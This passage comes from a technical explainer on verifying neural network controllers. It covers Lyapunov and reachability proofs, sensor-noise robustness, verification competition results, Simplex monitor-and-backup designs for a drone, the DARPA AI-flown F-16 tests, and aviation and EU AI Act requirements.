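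Once the search finds no more violations, a solver called dReal checks the whole region. It divides the region into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound the relevant quantities on each box. It accepts a box if the bounds prove the conditions there and splits it otherwise. If a box still fails when it is too small to split, training resumes with new samples from around it.

For the controller u = −tanh(0.6x), splitting a box of states can tighten the bound enough to prove that V = x² shrinks. The next state is 1.1x − tanh(0.6x), so for x between 4 and 5 it is at most 1.1 × 5 − tanh(2.4) = 4.52. This exceeds 4, so the bound does not prove that V shrinks. After a split, the box from 4 to 4.5 passes because its next state is at most 3.97. The box from 4.5 to 5 narrowly fails, with a bound of 4.51, but both of its halves pass. V therefore shrinks throughout the original box, and the first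 check failed only because its bound was too loose.

This procedure never finishes near the target, where both V and its rate of change approach zero. In the example, a small box from a to b passes only if b is less than about 1.45a, so the boxes must keep shrinking as they approach zero. The method therefore leaves out a small ball around the target and covers it with a separate proof based on the linearized loop. There it uses a quadratic function V_loc whose rate of change satisfies

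dV_loc/dt ≤ −(q − K|x|)|x|²

where q measures how fast the linearized loop settles and K bounds the effect of the loop's curvature. V_loc falls wherever |x| is below q/K. Linearization thus yields a region of known size, provided that K is a true upper bound.

The paper reports two numerical examples, each with three state variables and 80 hidden units in both networks. One is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and the other is an electromagnet that holds an iron ball in the air. The radii in the table are in scaled units, with every state variable running from −1 to 1.

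| | Lorenz system | Magnetic levitation |
|---|---|---|
| Samples used to identify the plant | 300 | 50 |
| Region checked | Each variable within 1 of zero | Air gap within 1.5 mm of 7 mm, with limits on flux and momentum |
| Radius left out by dReal | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Radius the local proof can cover | 0.83 | 0.062 |

If V falls at every point of a box, the guaranteed region of attraction is a level set, meaning all states where V is below some value, that lies entirely inside the box. The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole box because the state can move out through a side while V is falling. For the levitated ball, V falls over a larger region than any level set that fits in the box, so the true region of attraction may be larger than the guaranteed one.

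The local proof relies on an estimate of the loop's curvature from many sampled points in the ball. This estimate may be too low, like the sampled Lipschitz constant in the certificates for copied MPC. The proof would hold for the Lorenz system if the true curvature were up to eight times the estimate, but for the levitated ball only up to about 1.5 times. Interval arithmetic could replace the estimate with a rigorous bound.

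The proof for the levitated ball does include an actuator limit. A tanh at the controller's output, scaled to the permitted range, keeps the voltage within 2 volts of its steady value.

### Learning from noisy data without a plant model

The same method also works without a finished model of the plant. It assumes that the plant's velocity is a weighted sum of known functions, such as x₁, u or x₁x₃, with unknown weights. An experiment records states, actions and velocities, and solving linear equations then gives the weights. The list of functions must include every one that appears in the plant's dynamics, but it may also include extras.

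If the recorded velocities contain errors, many plants fit the data, and the Lyapunov function has to work for all of them. The identified model predicts the velocity F in a new state as a combination of the recorded velocities. Let g be the vector of coefficients in that combination, V′ the gradient of V, and Δ a matrix that bounds the combined size of the recording errors. The robust condition is

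2V′F + α|V′Δ|² + |g|²/α < 0

for some positive number α. The first term is twice the rate at which V changes under the identified model, and the other two bound the most that recording errors could add. Training adjusts α along with the two networks. Since one α has to serve for every state, the bound is looser than necessary in most of them.

Suppose an engineer uses this kind of bound to identify the growth factor in the running example. Every recorded step starts at x = 1 or x = −1, and each recorded next state may be off by up to 0.1. The growth factor is then uncertain by 0.1, whether there are ten recordings or a thousand. Averaging would remove random errors, but a worst-case bound has to allow for errors that all shift the estimate in the same direction. If the estimate is 1.1, the ratio k(x) must stay between 0.2 and 2.0, instead of between 0.1 and 2.1, to stabilize every plant that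 fits the data.

This robustness covers errors in the experiment used to identify the plant, but not sensor errors or outside forces while the controller is running. Under a constant force, one could prove only convergence to a small region around the target.

### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Robust control puts uncertainty about the machine into the mathematical model, in response to the common objection that stability proofs apply only to the model. If the growth factor in the running example can be anything from 0.8 to 1.4, the ratio k(x) must stay between 0.4 and 1.8. If the motor also delivers anywhere from 70 to 130 percent of the requested action, the permitted range narrows to between 0.57 and 1.38. The controller u = −0.6x is still within this range, and the proof holds even if both quantities change at every step.

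This is much stronger than a proof for one nominal plant, but every added uncertainty leaves fewer acceptable controllers. If the growth factor could be anything from 0.1 to 2.1, no ratio would pass. When the uncertainty is a large finite set of possible plants, the Berkeley thesis suggests easing this restriction by grouping similar plants into a few clusters and designing a controller for each cluster. The machine then needs a way to identify its cluster.

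The proof guarantees stability only for the perturbations it includes. The controller just shown to be stable for a wide range of growth factors and motor strengths becomes unstable with a two-step delay, even when the growth factor and motor strength are nominal. The proof doesn't show this because x² is a Lyapunov function only for the loop without delay.

Zenati and Aouf acknowledge that their analysis assumes continuous time and leaves out sampling, rounding and computing delays, all of which occur when a digital processor runs the network. IQCs can describe delays, so a later analysis could include them, but it would need a measured upper limit on the delay. Every other uncertainty in the model also needs a measured limit. If the real motor in the example delivers only 60 percent of the requested action and the growth factor is 1.4, the loop grows by 4 percent a step, even though the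 proof for 70 percent is correct.

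## Computing every state the closed loop can reach

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the loop can enter and checks whether that set overlaps the states the plant must avoid. Unlike a Lyapunov proof, it does not require someone to find a suitable function of the state.

The calculation starts from a set of possible states, such as all x between 0.9 and 1.1. A verification tool bounds the network's outputs over this set. It then puts the states and actions through the plant's equations, which gives a set containing every possible next state. Perturbations make this set larger. For example, an outside force of up to 0.02 adds 0.02 at each end. The tool repeats this for each step up to a chosen horizon. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, no run from the starting set can fail within that horizon. If the plant moves in continuous time, the sets must also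 cover the time between control updates, when a car could still hit an obstacle.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, because exact sets soon become too complicated to store. An overlap with the unsafe states may therefore be a false alarm. To show that a loop is unsafe, the tool has to find an actual run that reaches an unsafe state.

### Why the computed sets grow

In the running example, the controller u = −0.6x takes states between 0.9 and 1.1 to states between 0.45 and 0.55. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds the plant and the controller separately. The plant's term 1.1x lies between 0.99 and 1.21, and the action lies between −0.66 and −0.54, so their sum lies between 0.33 and 0.67. The lower limit of 0.33 combines x = 0.9 in the plant with x = 1.1 in the controller, but x cannot have both values at once.

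The computed set's width has grown from 0.2 to 0.34, a factor of 1.7, although the true width halves. The method adds the two gains, 1.1 and 0.6, whereas the real loop subtracts the second from the first. After ten steps, the computed set is 40 wide and the true set is 0.0002 wide.

With two or more state variables, enclosing the states in boxes makes the computed set grow further. If the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has sides 1.41 times as long. Drawing a new box after each of ten such rotations makes the sides 32 times as long, although rotation does not change the size of the square.

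### Keeping the state and the action together

Tools reduce this growth by recording how the action depends on the state, for example by bounding the network's output with linear functions of its input instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, one hidden unit of the two-unit network outputs x and the other outputs zero, so the upper and lower bounds are both −0.6x. Adding 1.1x gives 0.5x, so the computed set is exactly 0.45 to 0.55.

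The bounds are looser when a hidden unit can be either on or off. Suppose x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the true next set is −0.05 to 0.05. The best linear upper bound on a unit's output rises from zero at one end of its input range to 0.1 at the other. The lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of 0 for both units, the computed set is ±0.11, larger than the starting set. With a slope of 0.5 it is ±0.08, and with a slope of 1 it matches the true set. The verification program α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

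A zonotope represents a set as a center plus multiples of fixed vectors, with every multiplier between −1 and 1. In the running example, the starting set is 1 + 0.1s. The plant's term is 1.1 + 0.11s and the action is −0.6 − 0.06s. Both contain the same s, so they add up to exactly 0.5 + 0.05s. Rotating a zonotope only rotates its vectors, so zonotopes also avoid the growth that boxes cause under rotation. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the multipliers, so they can describe curved sets.

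A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. For the controller u = −tanh(0.6x) and the same starting set, a first-order Taylor model gives the next state as 0.563 + 0.067s, with an error of at most 0.0014. The table compares the results.

| Method | Next state under u = −tanh(0.6x) |
|---|---|
| True set | 0.497 to 0.632 |
| Taylor model | 0.494 to 0.632 |
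| Separate intervals | 0.412 to 0.717 |

Taylor models work well for a plant's smooth differential equations, and linear bounds work well for large networks. The tool CROWN-Reach combines the two by inserting the network's linear bounds into the plant's Taylor model.

Another remedy is to split the starting set and analyze each piece separately. With ten pieces, even separate intervals give a first-step result of 0.438 to 0.562 instead of 0.33 to 0.67. But each piece still grows by a factor of 1.7 per step, so splitting only delays the problem. The amount of computation also grows rapidly with the number of state variables, since splitting each of twelve variables into ten produces a trillion pieces. Splitting works better when combined with linear bounds. In the two-unit network, a single cut at zero makes the bounds exact on both sides.

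### Sensor errors that never stop

A proof for 50 steps does not cover step 51, so to cover all future steps, an engineer can look for an invariant set, a set of states that the loop cannot leave once inside. If the sensor error in the running example never exceeds 0.1, the states between −0.12 and 0.12 form such a set. From anywhere inside it, the next state is at most 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.12 from zero.

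Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, used this idea for a linear plant whose sensor an adversary can disturb at every step, with no time limit. They look for a range of measurements and a range of actions that pass two checks. They use a network verifier to check that measurements in the first range always produce actions in the second, and robust control theory to check that those actions, combined with the worst sensor errors, keep the measurements in the first range. If either check fails, the algorithm enlarges the ranges and tries again until both checks pass or the ranges exceed the permitted limits.

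If the plant is unstable, the analysis first splits the network into a linear controller that stabilizes the plant and a remainder, and bounds only the remainder. For the dead-zone network described earlier, the linear part is −0.6x and the remainder never exceeds 0.03. A sensor error of up to 0.1 changes the linear part by up to 0.06, so the two disturbances add up to at most 0.09. The loop at most doubles this, so a state that starts at zero stays within 0.18 of zero. This proves that the state stays bounded, but not that it settles at the target. With the dead-zone network, it doesn't settle there even without sensor errors.

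Wang and colleagues tested the method on a linearized cart-pole with errors in the measured pole angle. With a permitted deviation of 0.7 degrees, they could certify the network against sensor errors of about 0.07 degrees. This is small, but 5.3 times the error that a method based on the Lipschitz constant could certify. Their method also works when the controller rounds its actions to a few fixed levels, in which case the controller has no finite Lipschitz constant.

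They also designed an attack for the same loop. It calculates how the sensor error at each step would affect the pole's final angle and gives every error the sign that increases the deviation. With errors of 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random errors never moved the pole by more than 0.073 degrees. The attack moved it by 0.44 degrees within 50 seconds, because its errors reinforced the loop's oscillation. If the safety limit had been 0.2 degrees, the random trials would have missed the failure that the attack caused. The certificate bounds the deviation at 0.7 degrees, so the worst case for the linear model lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees.

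One study fitted a linear model to recorded data from a nonlinear cart-pole with unknown equations, and estimated the model's error from the spread of 100 refitted models. With data from 100 episodes, the certificate was nearly as strong as one computed from the true linearized model. But the estimated error is likely, not guaranteed, to cover the real error, so the result is not a strict proof for the nonlinear cart-pole.

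### The least noise that causes a failure

Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, calculate the smallest harmful sensor error for controllers that choose from a finite list of actions. The result is exact up to a small numerical tolerance.

Sensor noise affects such a plant only by changing which action the network chooses. The possible futures from one starting state therefore form a tree, with one branch for each action. At each state, the method calls a network verifier repeatedly to find the smallest sensor error that would make the network choose a given action. The noise a path requires is the largest error along it, so a path with errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 percent requires 0.4 percent. The search always extends the path that requires the least noise, so the first path to reach an unsafe state requires the least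 noise of any path that does. If the search stops early, the noise level it has reached is still a proven lower limit on the noise needed to reach an unsafe state.

The smallest harmful error was 0.63 percent of the sensor range for a network version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, 1.6 percent for a cart-pole, and 7.1 percent for an aircraft joining a formation. Noise at a single step was not enough to cause a failure in any of the experiments.

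On the cart-pole, Krish and colleagues compared this minimum with three attacks. The learned adversary of Zhang, Chen and colleagues first succeeded at 1.65 percent, close to the minimum, and succeeded every time at 2.5 percent. Two older attacks first succeeded at 13.2 and 14.7 percent. An engineer who relied on either would have overestimated the controller's tolerance more than eightfold.

The guarantee covers one starting state at a time. To search a whole region, Krish and colleagues sampled starting states, and their optimizer did not consistently find the worst known case for ACAS Xu. They also limited the cart-pole runs to 15 steps, so a longer attack might succeed with less noise. The method does not cover controllers with continuous actions. When the researchers applied the noise found for a 16-action version of the formation controller to the continuous original, the aircraft came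 closer together but did not collide.

### Verifying a network or verifying a loop

Network verification checks whether every input in a given set produces an acceptable output. For the controller u = −0.6x, a verifier can prove that inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 produce actions between −0.66 and −0.54. These bounds hold for any plant, so they cannot show that the loop is safe.

Tools for the network problem are much more advanced. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems by proving the requirement or finding a counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, took second place.

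How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden units, but each unit can be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The leading tools use branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces, and they compute linear bounds on each piece. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The competition now allows about two minutes for each.

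Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026, the judges counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. If the margin is tiny, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold when the network runs on a real processor.

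A network verifier can prove properties of a closed loop if the plant's equations are built into the network, so that one step of the loop becomes a single, larger network. The cersyve benchmark does this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that the loop never leaves a set of safe states, so one proof covers all future steps. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark checks a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its plant is a small network trained to approximate the drone, and the proof does not cover the approximation error.

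### What current tools can prove about loops

A separate yearly competition covers closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove the requirement on some of these benchmarks. A dash means no reported proof.

| Loop | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
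|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s (20) | – | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 412 | 135 | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | – | – | – |
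| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | – | – | – |

The set representation can matter more than the number of state variables. On the quadrotor, CORA used polynomial zonotopes and finished in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a smaller starting set, with positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4.

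Training also affects how easy a controller is to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times as fast as the other.

The cart-pole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and each of the 500 updates can enlarge the computed set. CORA succeeded only when the starting range of every variable was cut to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume. On the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's nonlinear speed limit, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the computed range of positions also grew far beyond the simulated one. JuliaReach proved the requirement when the range of starting velocities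 was halved.

A proof also depends on how often the controller updates its action. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its action continuously, while in the benchmarks the controller holds each action until the next update. On a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller with held actions meets the requirement, but immrax found that the continuous version violates it.

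The controllers in these loops are small compared with the networks in the other competition, with at most a thousand hidden units and five hidden layers. The tools proved and disproved essentially the same requirements as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

The benchmarks also include few of the perturbations that real machines face. None of the 12 tasks includes sensor errors or unknown plant parameters, and almost all the uncertainty is in the starting state. One exception is a unicycle robot with a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. JuliaReach treated that disturbance as a constant, so its proof does not cover one that changes during the run.

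## Assembling the evidence before deployment

Before a controller goes into service, an assessor has to combine the results of adversarial search, repeated trials, stability proofs and reachability analysis with tests on the real machine, and decide where the controller may operate.

### Operating conditions and failures

The assessor first writes down the conditions in which the controller must work and what counts as a failure. Doing this before testing keeps engineers from dismissing a bad result as an unusual case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach to machine learning. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) explains that developers define a concept of operations, an operational domain for the whole system, and an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions the AI component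 must handle.

Consider a hypothetical company that wants to inspect bridges with a small drone whose tilt is under the control of a neural network. Its assessor might set these terms:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Gusts | Up to 8 meters per second |
| Payload | 0 to 300 grams |
| Battery charge | 30 to 100 percent |
| Error in measured tilt | Up to 2 degrees |
| Failure | Tilt of more than 45 degrees at any time |
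| Acceptable failure rate | 1 flight in 1,000 |

If a simulator draws the four conditions independently and evenly from their ranges, all four fall in their worst tenth in only one flight out of 10,000. The assessor therefore tests the 16 combinations of extremes separately. An adversary then searches the conditions between the extremes, because the worst combination may lie there.

### From simulation to free flight

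Testing moves from simulation toward the real machine in four steps, and each can reveal causes of brittleness that another misses.

| Step | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Approximation error, poor fit, growing imitation errors, poor or narrow local optima | Overfitting to errors that the training and test simulators share |
| Real computer, simulated plant | Approximation error from rounding or pruning; late actions | Overfitting to the simulated plant |
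| Restrained hardware | Overfitting to simulated motors, friction and sensors | Errors that grow only in free motion |
| Flight in gradually harder conditions | Overfitting to simulated air flow; growing errors | Rare failures; conditions nobody has flown in |

**Simulation.** This is the only step where it is easy to compare many trained networks. The later steps test a single chosen controller, so they cannot show that another training run would have produced a better one.

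Suppose that near level flight the drone's network commands an angular acceleration of −64θ − 11.2ω, where θ is the tilt error and ω its rate of change. If the drone responds exactly as commanded, the loop tolerates a delay of up to 92 milliseconds. With a full battery and no payload, the drone responds 30 percent more strongly, and the delay margin falls to 78 milliseconds. The simulator uses a total delay of 50 milliseconds, counting the motors' lag as delay. In simulation, the network completes 3,000 random flights without a failure. To the extent that the simulator is accurate, this is just enough to support the 1-in-1,000 requirement at 95 percent confidence.

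**The real computer.** The drone's own computer now runs the network and exchanges signals with the simulator in real time. The network usually takes 2 milliseconds to compute an action, but it takes 35 when the computer is also processing camera images, which raises the total delay to 83 milliseconds. With that delay, a full battery and no payload, the drone would swing further and further while the computer processed images. The engineers reserve processor time for the network so that it never takes more than 5 milliseconds, which limits the total delay to 53.

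**Restrained hardware.** The engineers mount the drone in a frame that lets it tilt but not fly away. The real motors respond 15 milliseconds more slowly than the simulated ones, which brings the total delay to 68 milliseconds, only 10 below the margin. The engineers retrain the network with the measured delay and get a gentler controller, −36θ − 8.4ω, whose margin is 105 milliseconds under the same conditions. The new controller takes about a third longer to correct an error, and a steady push tilts the drone 78 percent further. Because the weights have changed, the engineers have to repeat the simulations and the computer test.

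The frame also affects the result. Friction in its bearings can damp an oscillation that would grow in free flight. Since the drone can't move sideways, a small error can't carry it into new conditions, such as the turbulent air beside a bridge pier.

In the free-flight test, the drone first hovers in still air above a net. The engineers then let it fly in increasingly strong wind, comparing the largest tilt error with the simulator's prediction before each increase.

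| Gusts | Predicted error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 4 degrees | 4 degrees |
| 5 m/s | 7 degrees | 8 degrees |
| 6 m/s | 9 degrees | 14 degrees |

The drone has not failed at 6 meters per second, since 14 degrees is far below 45. But the simulator evidently lacks something that matters in strong wind, so the successful simulated flights at 8 meters per second are no longer good evidence. The engineers stop at 6 and return to 5 meters per second.

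### A monitor and a backup controller

A network that passes all these tests may still fail in flight. In the Simplex design, the network normally controls the plant while a monitor tracks the plant's state. A switching rule transfers control to a simpler backup controller before the plant reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. The safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, all of which are easier to analyze than the network.

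Switching to the backup controller is safe under two conditions. First, there must be a set of states from which the backup keeps the plant safe under every allowed perturbation. A Lyapunov function or a reachability calculation can establish this. Second, the plant must still be in that set when the backup takes effect, whatever the network does in the meantime.

In the running example with actions limited to between −1 and 1, the backup u = −0.6x recovers from any state between −10 and 10. But before the next check, a faulty network could output u = 1 and move the state to 1.1x + 1. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup once |x| reaches 8.18. If an outside force of up to 0.1 acts at every step, the backup can recover only from states between −9 and 9, and the monitor has to switch at 7.18.

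For the drone, the monitor needs both the tilt and its rate of change. Suppose the backup can slow an outward rotation at 1,000 degrees per second squared or more, even on a weak battery in the strongest gust. A faulty network and a gust together could speed the rotation up at 1,500. The backup's torque takes effect up to 0.08 seconds after the last check that found the state safe.

If the drone is tilted but not rotating, it can tilt another 4.8 degrees and reach 120 degrees per second before the backup takes effect. The backup then needs 7.2 more degrees to stop it, so the monitor must switch at 33 degrees to keep the tilt below 45. If the drone is already rotating outward at 100 degrees per second, the monitor must switch at 8 degrees. A monitor that checked only the tilt and switched at 30 degrees could let this drone reach 67 degrees. Since the measured tilt may be off by 2 degrees,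 the two thresholds must be lowered to 31 and 6 degrees.

The backup also needs protection from whatever caused the network to fail. If the network and the backup share a faulty tilt sensor, the monitor may not detect the problem, and the backup may steadily tip the drone over. A separate sensor helps, but a weak motor would still affect both controllers, so the backup's guarantee has to cover that case.

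The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network, because rapid switching between two controllers can destabilize a plant even when each stabilizes it alone. The monitor can avoid this by waiting to switch back until the state has stayed well inside the safe set for some time, or by leaving the backup in control until the drone lands.

### The cost of false alarms

A conservative monitor sometimes takes control from a network that is working properly. In the running example without outside forces, a network that outputs u = −1 at x = 9 takes the same action as the backup would, but a threshold of 8.18 still triggers a switch. If the monitor can check the proposed action before the plant receives it, it can calculate that the next state is 8.9 and leave the network in control. On the drone, a quick but harmless turn can exceed the threshold of 8 degrees, so the company must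 accept either slower turns or more interruptions.

Sensor noise causes false alarms too. If the monitor checks the drone 100 times a second, it makes 60,000 checks in a ten-minute flight. If each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 5.8 percent of flights have at least one. If the network would fail on one flight in 1,000, about 58 of every 59 alarms are false.

If the backup lands the drone immediately and one in 50 emergency landings wrecks it, false alarms would destroy about 1.2 drones per 1,000 flights, while the monitor would save at most one. The company would lose fewer drones without the monitor, although it could still be worthwhile if uncontrolled crashes endanger people and emergency landings don't.

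Requiring two alarms in a row nearly eliminates false alarms from noise that is independent between checks, but does little against errors that persist, such as a sensor offset. It also delays the switch by a hundredth of a second, so the threshold for a drone that isn't rotating falls from 33 degrees to about 30.

### Reaching a decision

Suppose the drone has made 60 flights in gusts of up to 5 meters per second without a failure. By the formula for runs of successes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent. The evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from simulation, and the flights tested the simulator's predictions only in moderate wind.

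Multiplying the failure rates of the network and its backup gives the correct crash rate only if the backup's rate holds in the situations where the network fails. Suppose the network gets into trouble on one flight in 1,000 and the backup fails in one case out of 100. The product is one crash in 100,000 flights. But if half of the network's failures come from a sensor error that also prevents the monitor from detecting the problem, the rate is about one in 2,000.

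The assessor could reasonably allow flights in gusts of up to 5 meters per second, provided that the backup is active and nobody is underneath. People must stay clear because the real drone has not yet demonstrated the required failure rate. The assessor would refuse permission for gusts of 8 meters per second until the engineers can explain the extra tilt at 6 meters per second. In service, the company would record every switch to the backup. If switches are much more common than predicted in simulation, the assessor should review the permission without waiting for a crash.

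### The AI-flown F-16s

The US military followed a similar sequence with fighter jets. AI agents in the Air Combat Evolution program, run by the research agency DARPA, went from simulated dogfights to controlling a real jet in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). They first flew the X-62A, a specially modified F-16, in December 2022. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that one purpose of such flights is to check how live flight differs from the simulator.

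The teams widened the conditions gradually. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they began with defensive maneuvers, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The X-62A also has a safety trip system. The official credited its design with allowing the team to update agents from flight data and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

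Two pilots in the cockpit monitored the aircraft and switched between agents during the tests but never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials declined to disclose how often the aircraft beat the human pilot and said the tests were meant to show that such agents can be tested safely.

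The team flew 21 test flights with various agents and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way. If the flights had been independent trials of one controller, 21 without a takeover would put the takeover rate below about 13 percent at 95 percent confidence. Because the agents and software changed, even this modest bound does not apply to any one agent. The results are better evidence for the test procedure and its safeguards than for the reliability of a particular agent.

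In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with added equipment but no change to the jet's core software. A pilot stays on board to monitor the agent and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. The announcement gives no performance results, and the program manager acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. A pilot can serve as the backup when there is time to react, but the drone in the example allows 0.08 seconds, so it needs an automatic backup.

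### Aviation guidance and standards

Established aviation standards such as DO-178 are designed for conventional software, which is developed from written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes these standards as insufficient for neural networks, because they get their behavior from data. EASA has responded with learning assurance, a counterpart to the assurance process for conventional software.

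EASA's rules are still unfinished. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

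The rulemaking builds on guidance for AI that assists people or works with them, according to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA (2026) opened a newer draft of that guidance for comment until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Many of the controllers discussed so far would need guidance that covers both.

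Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, due on December 31, 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so publishing the standard will not settle how to approve a controller trained that way.

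The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, in force since August 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023). An assessor still has to choose a property that matters, since a bound on the network's output alone does not show that the control loop is stable.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices (both examples are from the law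 firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

Article 15 will not apply directly to many of the machines in which neural network controllers are most common. The same regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few articles of the Act apply. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Civil aviation also adopts the Act's requirements through its own legislation, which is the purpose of EASA's rulemaking. Where Article 15 applies directly, models already on the market before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting its requirements, as long as their design does not change significantly.

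The European Commission's *Article 15* contains some requirements that an assessor can check and others that have no stated threshold. The table compares them with those in the other documents.

| Demand | Source | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | EASA guidance | Yes, by comparing them with the conditions tested |
| Declare accuracy and how it was measured | Article 15 | Yes, by repeating the measurement |
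| Prove a stated robustness property | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Yes, but a result about the closed loop also needs a plant model |
| Provide backup or fail-safe plans (optional) | Article 15 | Yes, by triggering the switch on purpose |
| Resist inputs designed to cause mistakes, "where appropriate" | Article 15 | Only after someone sets limits on the attack |
| Reach an "appropriate" level of robustness | Article 15 | No, because the article sets no level |
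| Be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Article 15 | No, because a better controller may always exist |

A testable requirement may still measure the wrong thing. A provider could truthfully declare a smaller average error for the dead-zone network described earlier than for a controller that works better. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, suggests that a system might safely interrupt its operation when it detects an anomaly or leaves its predetermined limits. A factory robot can often do this by stopping, but a drone that stops its motors falls, so its fail-safe plan has to include a controller that can land it.
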